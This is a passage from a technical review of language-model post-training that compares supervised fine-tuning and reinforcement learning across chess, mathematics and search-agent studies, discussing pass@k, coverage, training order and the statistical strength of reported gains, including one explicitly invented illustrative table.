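Shen and colleagues most directly tested how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For pass@1, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. For pass@16, the larger models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often helped more. These results support expansion less than Zhang and colleagues' results on their hardest problems do.

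On difficult puzzles, reinforcement learning made some correct moves more likely that had been nearly absent before. Shen and colleagues count a move as nearly absent if its probability was below 5%. But a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so in many of these cases training may have only reweighted moves the model could already produce. Training also made wrong moves more likely on the same kind of puzzle, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

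Shen and colleagues' results also seem to contradict the finding that reinforcement learning adds less after thorough pretraining. In chess, and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. But Shen and colleagues tracked pass@1 on problems that left room for improvement, while Zhang and colleagues tracked pass@128, which extra pretraining had already raised. More pretraining can make selection easier to learn and also leave fewer problems for reinforcement learning to make solvable.

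## Changing the order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most developers run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), so a gain in the finished model may come from SFT, from RL or from the two together. To separate these effects, researchers can train copies of one base model in four ways: SFT only, RL only, SFT then RL, and RL then SFT. They then measure pass@1, coverage and support loss for the base model and each trained model.

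The numbers below are invented and describe 100 test problems with 256 attempts at each. The last column covers the 20 problems that the base model never solved but the SFT-only model did.

| Training (invented numbers) | pass@1 | Problems solved | Lost from the base model's | Success rate on the 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10% | 60 | – | 0% |
| SFT only | 20% | 76 | 4 | 3% |
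| RL only | 35% | 55 | 6 | 0% |
| SFT then RL | 52% | 72 | 7 | 45% |
| RL then SFT | 24% | 73 | 5 | 3% |

Models without SFT never solve these 20 problems, so here SFT made them solvable. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate from 3% to 45%. A developer who compared only the base model with the SFT-then-RL model would see a rise from 0% to 45% and might credit reinforcement learning with all of it.

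The two orders end with almost the same coverage but very different pass@1, because SFT undid much of the gain when it came last. Each model should also be compared with the one it started from, because the count of losses from the base model doesn't show that reinforcement learning after SFT lowered coverage from 76 problems to 72.

Sometimes neither SFT nor RL raises coverage alone, but SFT followed by RL does. SFT can make a behaviour common enough to appear during a long RL run but still too rare to show up in a test. This may have happened with Gemma in Qu's experiment.

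### Accuracy in both orders

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all four ways. These are the accuracy scores in percent, and the average is over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 | 14.1 | 64.8 |
| SFT only | 47.3 | 21.2 | 83.0 |
| RL only | 49.4 | 21.2 | 83.6 |
| SFT then RL | 52.5 | 24.5 | 86.4 |
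| RL then SFT | 37.4 | 10.5 | 73.6 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) after SFT raised the average by 5.2 points, whereas SFT after RL lowered it by 12.0. On AIME 2024, the RL-then-SFT model scored below the base model. Adding a KL penalty to the SFT stage to limit this loss raised the model's average only to 38.3.

One explanation is that SFT overwrites what reinforcement learning changed. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT moved a model's parameters much further than reinforcement learning did in every layer. The paper adds that the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates.

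The model ended ten points below 47.3, the score for SFT alone, though it should have ended near that score if SFT had simply overwritten the earlier stage. Fu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning left the model less able to learn from later training. Its output had become almost deterministic. SFT quickly made the output more varied while accuracy dropped sharply, and the variety levelled off after about 90 steps. When SFT started from the base model instead, variety rose briefly and then kept falling as accuracy improved.

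*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the answers and a larger teacher model scores every token. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning brought the student to 38.5% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, within 3.6 points of the teacher. Distillation then lowered it to 28.4%, about the same as the 29.2% that the base model reached through distillation alone. Throughout this decline, the student's token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, which is the objective of distillation.

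These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the RL-then-SFT model has stopped solving some problems altogether or solves them less often. None of the studies discussed here reports coverage for both orders under equal compute, so there are no measurements to compare with the invented table, where the two orders have similar coverage.

### What SFT gives reinforcement learning to choose from

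*Select and Improve* always runs SFT before RL and varies the data in each stage. Its problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps around at 11, so 7 + 10 gives 6. Each problem also uses new symbols for the numbers, which makes it harder for the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to rely on arithmetic it has already learned.

An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of steps. For example, starting with 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result, and asks for the starting number.

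The researchers wrote solutions in two styles. Forward reasoning takes the steps in order, which suits evaluation problems. On an inversion problem, it requires carrying an unknown x through every step and then solving an equation. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from last to first, which suits inversion problems but is awkward for evaluation.

They fine-tuned models on 2,048 solved problems of two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of either two to five steps or six to nine. The table gives pass@1 in percent on new problems of six to nine steps.

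| SFT solutions | Test problems | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

Models that had seen only one style never improved on the problems that style didn't suit. On these long problems, the unsuitable style did hardly better than the 9.1% expected from guessing randomly among 11 symbols, so the correct answers that reinforcement learning could reinforce were mostly lucky.

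The model with mixed solutions learned to match the style to the problem, which the paper calls strategy selection. Strategy improvement means carrying out a style more accurately. Training on the shorter problems produced strategy selection but little or no strategy improvement. A model that always chose the right style, but carried it out no better than the single-style models did after SFT, would score about 97% on evaluation and 39% on inversion. The mixed model scored lower on both, at 91.5% and 32.2%. Its inversion score reached 94.1% only with training on longer problems.

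The paper attributes the gain mainly to selection, but selection's share depends on which effect is counted first. The mixed model's overall score rose by 49 points, from 47.0% to 95.7%. Perfect selection with the original skills would give about 70%, a gain of 23 points from selection. Random selection with the improved skills would give about 55%, leaving 41 points for selection. Because the two effects multiply, neither figure is uniquely correct.

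Selection can also look like a general preference for one style. When 90% of the reinforcement learning problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Someone who tracked only the style would conclude that training had amplified forward reasoning, although the model was choosing its method to suit each problem.

In this experiment, SFT enabled the model to produce both styles, and the researchers saw no new style emerge from reinforcement learning. They didn't train an RL-only model, so the results don't show which styles reinforcement learning would have produced without the SFT examples. Measuring coverage would help little here, because random guessing among 11 symbols solves 99.8% of problems within 64 attempts.

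### Counting distinct solutions after each stage

When a task can be solved in many ways, one can count how many different solutions a model writes. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) did this for every row of the table except RL-then-SFT, using public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the SFT model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the SFT-then-RL model was ProRL.

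Each model wrote 256 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The researchers grouped answers that shared many short character sequences and treated each group as one solution path. They counted paths separately for correct and incorrect answers.

SFT increased the number of correct paths but left many incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of incorrect paths, whether it started from the base model or the SFT model, and usually reduced the number of correct ones too. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT adds correct paths and reinforcement learning then removes incorrect ones.

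The path counts partly reflect how many answers each model got right. If a base model solves a problem in 5 of 256 attempts, it can have at most 5 correct paths. If SFT raises that to 150, the number of correct paths can rise a lot without any new method. The number of incorrect paths can also fall just because there are fewer incorrect answers. The drop in correct paths after reinforcement learning is more informative, since it generally happened while the number of correct answers was rising. Drawing the same number of correct answers from each model before grouping them would make the comparison fairer, though two wordings of one method could still count as two paths.

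In a second analysis, the researchers sorted single sentences into 2,000 clusters by meaning and ranked the clusters by how often a model used them. Use fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times steeper, and SFT made it about a third as steep. For example, if a base model used its 100th most-used cluster 37% as often as its most-used one, reinforcement learning would lower that to about 8%, and SFT would raise it to about 72%.

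In two exceptions, reinforcement learning increased the number of correct paths for Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed it for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on two of the three benchmarks. Different developers had trained these models on different data, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math models could handle only 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the distilled ones. As a partial check, Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model themselves, with one solution per problem, and got similar results.

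ProRL started from the distilled model, so the 36 problems it gained and the 163 it lost show only the effect of reinforcement learning after SFT. They don't show whether ProRL solves fewer problems than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model before either stage.

### Whether a better SFT score predicts a better final score

If a model learns solutions during SFT and reinforcement learning makes it produce them more often, the SFT model with the highest pass@1 may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) tested this by training hundreds of models on different SFT data and then applying GRPO. In one set of Llama-3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

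They compared two ways of predicting how the models would rank on pass@1 after reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

| Model | What varied in SFT | Prediction from pass@1 | Prediction from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Amount of data and repetition | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Amount of data and repetition | 0.78 | 0.92 |
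| Llama-3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Repeating the same data up to eight times gave a better score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than repeating it twice, but a worse score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly but led to a lower final score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more SFT raised the score before reinforcement learning and lowered it afterward.

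Reweighting would produce this pattern because it makes the model succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally. But Kang and colleagues predicted pass@1, not coverage, so their results don't rule out that reinforcement learning also made some new problems solvable.

Other studies suggest that variety in the model's output is part of the explanation. In *PriFT* (2026), an SFT variant called DFT scored higher before reinforcement learning but gained less from it, especially on pass@16. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a form of SFT that leaves the output more varied. Its model improved slowly early in reinforcement learning but then overtook the one that began with standard SFT. However, Acikgoz and colleagues compared starting models of similar accuracy and found that on-policy distillation prepared a model for reinforcement learning better than SFT did, and that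 overall variety didn't account for the difference.

Stopping SFT too early is also a problem. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of one SFT run. Starting from the 1,000-step checkpoint, the model still generalised poorly after reinforcement learning. Starting from 2,000 steps, reinforcement learning gave much better results, although the SFT model's own score had risen only moderately. Further SFT, up to 4,000 steps, did no harm.

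### Reinforcement learning without SFT first

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL on pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Each training problem came with about 23 worked solutions. The SFT runs normally used one per problem, chosen at random, while RL used only the final answers.

For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) alone beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GSM8K pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. On pass@32, all three methods did about equally well.

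Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining but slightly lowered it after SFT. SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably, by about as much as reinforcement learning did when it came first. Most of the improvement therefore appears after the first stage, whichever method is used. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning expands the model's range unless SFT comes before it. Another possibility is that either method can teach this model to solve the same GSM8K problems, leaving little for a second stage to add.

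The result changed when the SFT data was more varied, with all 23 solutions per problem. SFT alone then had the highest pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT then RL had the highest pass@1. The worked solutions widened coverage, while reinforcement learning raised the success rate but somewhat reduced coverage, as in the invented table. Reinforcement learning alone also did less well relative to SFT on the harder MATH benchmark.

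Some losses appeared outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, whereas reinforcement learning hardly changed it. An experiment that measures support loss only on the trained subject would miss these losses.

The researchers also tried both methods at once, computing an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update from the same parameters at every step and applying the average. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than SFT or reinforcement learning alone. They trained the SFT and reinforcement learning runs until progress stopped, without matching compute, and did not test reinforcement learning followed by SFT.

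### What else changes with the order

A later stage can erase what an earlier one added, so a low final score after reinforcement learning and then SFT doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributed nothing. Researchers need to test the model on the same problems after every stage. Zhao and colleagues treat preserving earlier gains as a separate job for post-training, which they call behavioural consolidation. The loss may also depend on training before either stage. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), pass@8 on a set of 89 computer tasks fell from 46.1% to 39.3% over 20 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT, but held steady in a model with mid-training. That was a single run, and the drop amounted to six tasks.

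The best settings also depend on the order. A learning rate that suits SFT on a base model may harm a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, the mixed model ended reinforcement learning with an average reward of 97% at the chosen learning rate and 54% at a rate five times higher. Doubling the KL penalty at the higher rate raised the reward to 96%. If the researchers had tried only the higher rate with the original penalty, they would have missed most of their main result. Poor settings can also make a rival method look better than it is. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* cites a warning by Limozin and colleagues (2026) that several comparisons with SFT then RL used SFT baselines that were too weak. A fair experiment would tune each order separately, with the same number of trial runs for each.

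SFT data often come from a stronger teacher model, so the models being compared differ in more than training order. Matsutani and colleagues' main SFT models learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while their RL-only models did not. When SFT followed by RL solves more problems than RL alone, the extra ability may come from the teacher. Researchers can check this by adding a version in which SFT uses only the base model's own correct answers. If coverage rises with the teacher's solutions but not with the model's own, the extra ability came from the teacher.

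The RL-only model may also fail because it hasn't learned the required format. When *ACLArena* (2026) applied reinforcement learning without prior SFT to tasks that require a search tool, the share of validly formatted answers fell and more answers hit the length limit. Starting every model with a short SFT stage that teaches only the format would remove this disadvantage.

Training in two stages usually uses more compute than training in one, so if SFT followed by RL beats either stage alone, the extra compute may be the reason. Researchers can control for this by extending the SFT-only and RL-only runs until each has used as much compute as the two-stage runs.

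## Same problems, two training methods

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. Both were agents, meaning language models that can call tools, such as a search engine, before they answer. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning let the agent answer questions it could not answer before, while SFT made it unable to answer some questions it previously could.

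### Counting attempts and searches

For agents that use tools, Zhai and colleagues define PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T tool calls. They estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, using a separate set of attempts for each T. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

One of their examples is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The first search finds the article on the film, which names the director, and the agent needs that name for the second search. An agent limited to one search can't use the name it finds, and trying again doesn't help because each attempt starts without the earlier results. Suppose the agent would guess the right name, without looking it up, once in 10,000 attempts. With 64 attempts of one search each, it would have a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the director's article, whereas a single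 attempt with two searches could get there every time.

### One base model, 200 questions

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with instructions for the search tool in its prompt. Zhai and colleagues tested it on three categories of 100 problems each:

- Mathematics problems from MATH-500, without a tool. Neither method trained on mathematics, so this category is a control.
- Comparison questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from two articles. The question names both things to look up, so the two searches are independent.
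- Sequential questions from HotPotQA, like the one about the director, in which the second search depends on the result of the first.

For each HotPotQA question, the tool searched only ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and returned the one whose words best matched the query.

Both methods used the same 100 comparison questions and 100 sequential questions for training. In SFT, the model learned to imitate one demonstration per question. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with attempts sampled in groups of eight per question. Each attempt allowed up to five searches and earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the key. The researchers then sampled 64 attempts per test problem at each search limit. These are the problems each model solved at least once, with up to five searches for the HotPotQA questions.

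| Category | Base | After SFT | After RL | SFT gained / lost | RL gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (untrained) | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Sequential questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

The RL model solved nine sequential questions that the SFT model missed, and it missed one that the SFT model solved.

With a single attempt, the RL model scored slightly lower on these questions than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%). It matched the base model at about four attempts and was four questions ahead at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where trained models led with few attempts and base models caught up with more. Zhai and colleagues therefore conclude that reinforcement learning on sequential questions mainly expands capability.

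### How much could be chance

The RL model and the base model differed on six sequential questions, which split 5 to 1. McNemar's paired test again treats each of the six as a fair coin toss. Of the 64 possible outcomes, 14 are at least that uneven, so p ≈ 0.22. The SFT model had 3 gains and 7 losses, which gives p ≈ 0.34. Neither trained model is clearly different from the base model.

The 9-to-1 split between the two trained models is better evidence, with p ≈ 0.02. But it is the most uneven of nine comparisons (three pairs of models in three categories), and chance would fairly often produce a p-value that low in at least one of nine. Pooling the RL model's results on comparison and sequential questions gives 10 gains and 2 losses against the base model, with p ≈ 0.04. This is modest evidence that reinforcement learning increased the number of search questions the agent answers within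 64 attempts.

The mathematics category shows how large the differences can be without any relevant training. Reinforcement learning gained three problems and lost three. SFT gained five and lost none (p ≈ 0.06), which is more lopsided than the 5 to 1 that Zhai and colleagues present as expansion. SFT on search questions may have improved mathematics in a general way, such as through better formatting, but few people would take those five problems as evidence of new mathematical ability.

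Rerunning the base model would also produce gains. Its coverage of sequential questions rose from 67.5% with 16 attempts to 77% with 64, or nearly five questions per doubling. An unchanged model should gain as many questions in a rerun as it would by doubling its attempts, so we would expect four or five gains and as many losses. The RL model's five gains are therefore ordinary, but it had only one loss, fewer than expected. Training that made rare successes more frequent would reduce losses without making any question newly solvable.

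Zhai and colleagues defend their counts with a bootstrap, a method that simulates repeated evaluations from the observed success rates. For sequential questions, the intervals are 2 to 8 gains and 1 to 5 losses. They say the expansion therefore differs significantly from zero. But an unchanged model would also show gains above zero, and the two intervals overlap. The simulation also assigns a success rate of exactly zero to every question on which all 64 attempts failed, although the true rate could be as high as 4.6%.

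These calculations don't cover variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model only once. An RL checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 sequential questions instead of 81, though the average training reward showed no upward trend between the two checkpoints. A variant with an extra reward for finding new combinations of paragraphs also solved 78, with 4 gains and 3 losses, but a hardware conflict had ended that run early.

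### The lead with only one search

The base model solved 67 of the 100 sequential questions with one search, which suggests that many of them don't need two. The table gives the number solved within 64 attempts at each search limit.

| Searches allowed | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

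The small collection of paragraphs probably explains much of this. Even if the tool returned one of the ten paragraphs at random, 64 attempts would have a 99.9% chance of turning up any particular one at least once. An agent that happens to get the director's article first can read the nationality there without searching for the film. Many attempts can therefore replace a second search here, though they could not if the agent were searching the whole web.

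The RL model already leads by four questions with one search, when no attempt can use one result to write the next query. Allowing five searches instead of one added ten questions to each model's total. These results count against the claim that the expansion is specific to tasks requiring sequential searches. The comparison questions also count against it, because reinforcement learning gained five and lost one there, the same as on the sequential questions. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless call the expansion small on comparison questions and substantial on sequential ones.

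The SFT model's deficit also varies with the search limit. It trails the base model by 13 questions with one search, four with two, one with three and four with five. The demonstrations it was trained on always used two searches, so it may have learned to start with a search that is useful only if a second one follows.

Some of the differences have little to do with searching. Without search, the SFT model solved 67 of the 100 comparison questions within 64 attempts, compared with 6 for the base model and 24 for the RL model. These questions often ask which of two named things came first or is larger, so guessing works well. The base model probably scored low because it seldom gave a direct answer when it could not search.

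Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) cannot fall as the search limit T grows, assuming that an agent leaves extra searches unused. But when the limit rose from two searches to five, the base model's single-attempt accuracy on comparison questions fell from 31.6% to 18.6%, while the RL model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The RL model was slightly behind with two searches and well ahead with five, which suggests that training partly taught it when to stop searching.

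### Queries, reasoning and search plans

Zhai and colleagues used three tests to find out what reinforcement learning had changed on sequential questions.

They first took 200 successful attempts by the RL model and measured how well the base model predicted each part. The base model's perplexity, which is higher for text it predicts less well, was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning and answers. They infer that the RL model differs from the base model mainly in how it uses the paragraphs it finds. But queries often repeat names from the question, which makes them easier to predict whichever model wrote them. Checking the inference would require the same two figures for the base model's own successful attempts, which the paper doesn't give. On successful attempts by the SFT model, the base model's perplexities were 2.73 and 3.93, so the SFT model had moved further from the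 base model in both parts.

The second test counted the different sequences of queries that each model wrote in 64 attempts at a question. The base model averaged 40.1, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. Of the RL model's sequences, 83.9% never appeared in the base model's attempts, compared with 97.7% for the SFT model. A second set of 64 attempts by the base model would also contain many new sequences, since most of its attempts already differ from one another. The SFT model's drop to 14.7 is much harder to explain by chance, and it shows that SFT made the agent's searches far more uniform.

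In the third test, the researchers took the searches and results from one model's first successful attempt at each question, removed the reasoning, and had either model write the answer.

| Searches from | Answer by base model | Answer by RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 of 77 | 11 of 77 |
| RL model | 12 of 81 | 12 of 81 |

The scores differ by only one or two answers, so the swap doesn't show whether searching or reasoning improved more. The scores are also low, given that every set of searches came from an attempt that had ended in a correct answer. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which asked for an answer without any reasoning. The strict comparison with the answer key may also contribute, because it counts a correct answer in different words as wrong.

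They also read the attempts at the five gained questions. In all five, the base model found what it needed in its first search, but then rephrased the question, wrote an overly specific query or picked the wrong name. The RL model began with nearly the same search and then copied the right name into the next query. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the base model reached a useful state and chose badly from there. This is the study's most specific evidence of what changed, though it covers only five questions and the readers knew which model had written each attempt.

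### Expansion and reweighting in the same result

Zhai and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning reweights strategies the base model already had, without meaningfully adding new ones. This is compatible with their claim of expansion, because one statement is about steps and the other is about whole answers.

As in the earlier five-step problem, modest improvements in each step can multiply into a large change in how often the whole answer is correct. The base model may sometimes have picked out the right name and sometimes written a working second query, but too rarely to do both in the same attempt within 64 tries. Making each step more frequent is reweighting, but it can count as expansion when whole answers are judged at a threshold of 1 in 64.

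The two claims do conflict under the paper's formal definition, which puts a question within a model's capability if the chance of solving it is above zero with unlimited attempts. Reweighting can't raise a chance of zero, so by that definition it never expands capability. Zhai and colleagues say that the gained questions lay beyond the base model "at any sampling budget", but their evidence covers only 64 attempts. Giving the base model 1,024 fresh attempts at each of the five questions would take 5,120 attempts, fewer than the 6,400 they used to test one model on one category at one search limit.

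Reweighting can also explain how coverage rose while single-attempt accuracy fell. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The base model solves easy questions on 72% of attempts and hard ones on 0.6%, while the trained model solves them on 63% and 4%. Average accuracy drops from 36.3% to 33.5%, but the chance of solving a hard question within 64 attempts rises from 32% to 93%. Any change that makes an agent's choices more varied, such as a higher sampling temperature, could have this effect. The researchers tested only a temperature of 0.7 and list other temperatures among the most important next experiments.

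### Different demonstrations and different compute

Because both methods used the same 200 questions, Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the learning signal and argue that the agent's own exploration caused the expansion. But the two models also learned from different text. The researchers built each SFT demonstration from HotPotQA's annotations, using the titles of the two relevant paragraphs as search queries and fixed phrases for much of the reasoning. The RL model learned from its own attempts, which contained varied queries, including ones that failed. SFT's losses may therefore come from this one style of demonstration.

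A theoretical result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its simplified setting, a model trained with SFT ends up using only the strategies that the demonstrations support best, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. The outcome of SFT therefore depends on the source of the demonstrations. In the paper's example, Qwen3-32B wrote the demonstrations for two smaller models, and the Gemma model lost ability on far more of the other tasks than the Qwen model did. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training subject, the smaller Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

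The amount of training also differed. Reinforcement learning generated 16,000 attempts, or 80 per question, and took about 55 hours on one graphics processor. SFT made three passes over 200 demonstrations in about 12 minutes, so reinforcement learning ran about 275 times as long. More passes over the same demonstrations would probably not close the gap and might narrow the agent's searches further. A fairer comparison would use the 55 hours to generate attempts with the base model and then train on the successful ones.

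The starting model's familiarity with tools also affects which method looks better. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) summarises earlier work in which small or poorly prepared models often gained nothing from reinforcement learning, while training on good demonstrations alone produced strong results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could search and answer well enough to earn rewards from the start.

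Nobody yet knows how far results on search agents extend to current models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that almost all the published studies it reviews trained older model families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It also describes a single-run comparison by the developers of the search agent R1-Searcher, in which partial credit for overlapping words worked better than a reward for exact answers. Zhai and colleagues used exact answers as the reward and the test, so the wording of answers may have influenced both.

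### The opposite result in mathematics

A similar comparison in mathematics had the opposite result. In the experiment from *The Invisible Leash* described earlier, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath-103K dataset, SFT gained more problems than it lost, while DAPO lost more than it gained. The scores, all percentages, show how the ranking changes with the number of attempts.

| Benchmark | SFT, 1 attempt | DAPO, 1 attempt | Base, 256 | SFT, 256 | DAPO, 256 |
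|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |

DAPO matched or beat SFT on every benchmark with one attempt, but SFT was ahead on four of the five with 256 attempts. On OlympiadBench, the sixth benchmark, coverage at 256 attempts was 78.2% for the base model, 81.8% after SFT and 72.9% after DAPO.

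These differences are far too large to be sampling luck. Over all six benchmarks, the paired test gives p below 0.0001 for SFT and lower still for DAPO. Each result is based on more than 150 changed problems, whereas Zhai and colleagues' results for sequential questions are based on 6 and 10.

The demonstrations may explain the reversal. DeepMath-103K has about 500 times as many problems as the HotPotQA training set, and SFT on it teaches full mathematical solutions rather than one fixed pattern of two searches. Other differences between the training runs may also matter. *The Invisible Leash* compares complete training recipes and cautions that identifying which components cause the gains and losses would require matched changes to each one.

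*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) finds the same ordering in three public models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a distilled version of it, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which adds reinforcement learning to the distilled version. SFT by distillation raised coverage on AIME, and the RL model left more problems unsolved than the SFT model. Both methods made some problems solvable and others unsolvable. Because different developers trained these models on different data, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the training problems.

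Matching training data can also change how the two methods compare on accuracy. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT reached mathematical ability comparable to that of reinforcement learning when both were trained on the same number of problems.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model on its own correct answers. The comparison used no outside demonstrations. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the problems were chains of operations on whole numbers. One problem, abridged, is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median (652).

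Chaudhry used three sets of training problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. On the first two sets, GRPO and RFT each had 19,200 attempts to learn from. The base model generated all of RFT's attempts before training, while for GRPO the current model generated new ones at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs and used one published recipe for GRPO, so any GRPO lead is unlikely to be due to poor RFT settings. The table gives averages over three training runs for each method, in percent.

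| Training | Most likely answer correct | pass@1 when sampling | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |

The first column shows results when the model always chooses the most likely token. GRPO leads RFT by 8 to 11 points in that column, but neither method solves more problems than the base model within 64 attempts. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO makes occasional successes reliable but doesn't widen coverage.

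Much of the improvement in sampled answers was available without training. Always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding) raised the base model's accuracy from 42.5% to 67.3%, which is 72% of the gain in sampled accuracy from GRPO training on the mixed set. Formatting also affected accuracy. In a single control run, rewarding any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3% but lowered greedy accuracy to 63.7%.

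RFT's training data explains part of why it trails GRPO. Hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in its mixed set, because the base model rarely solves them. Most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard test problems. Chaudhry also ran RFT in three rounds on the curated set, with new attempts from the improved model each time. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between RFT and GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO learning from failed attempts, generating fresh attempts more often, using a higher learning rate or making more attempts on that set.

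With equal numbers of attempts, the two methods still used different amounts of compute. On the easy problems, RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million, because RFT trained on its correct answers several times. On the mixed problems, GRPO used more tokens than RFT, 23.0 million compared with 15.9 million. GRPO led by similar margins in both cases, so the number of training tokens probably doesn't explain its lead.

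A single training run can also be misleading, because results vary between repeated runs. The three GRPO models trained on easy problems scored 77.7%, 70.0% and 75.3%. Running the same trained model on a different machine changed whether its most likely answer was correct on 6 to 10% of problems.

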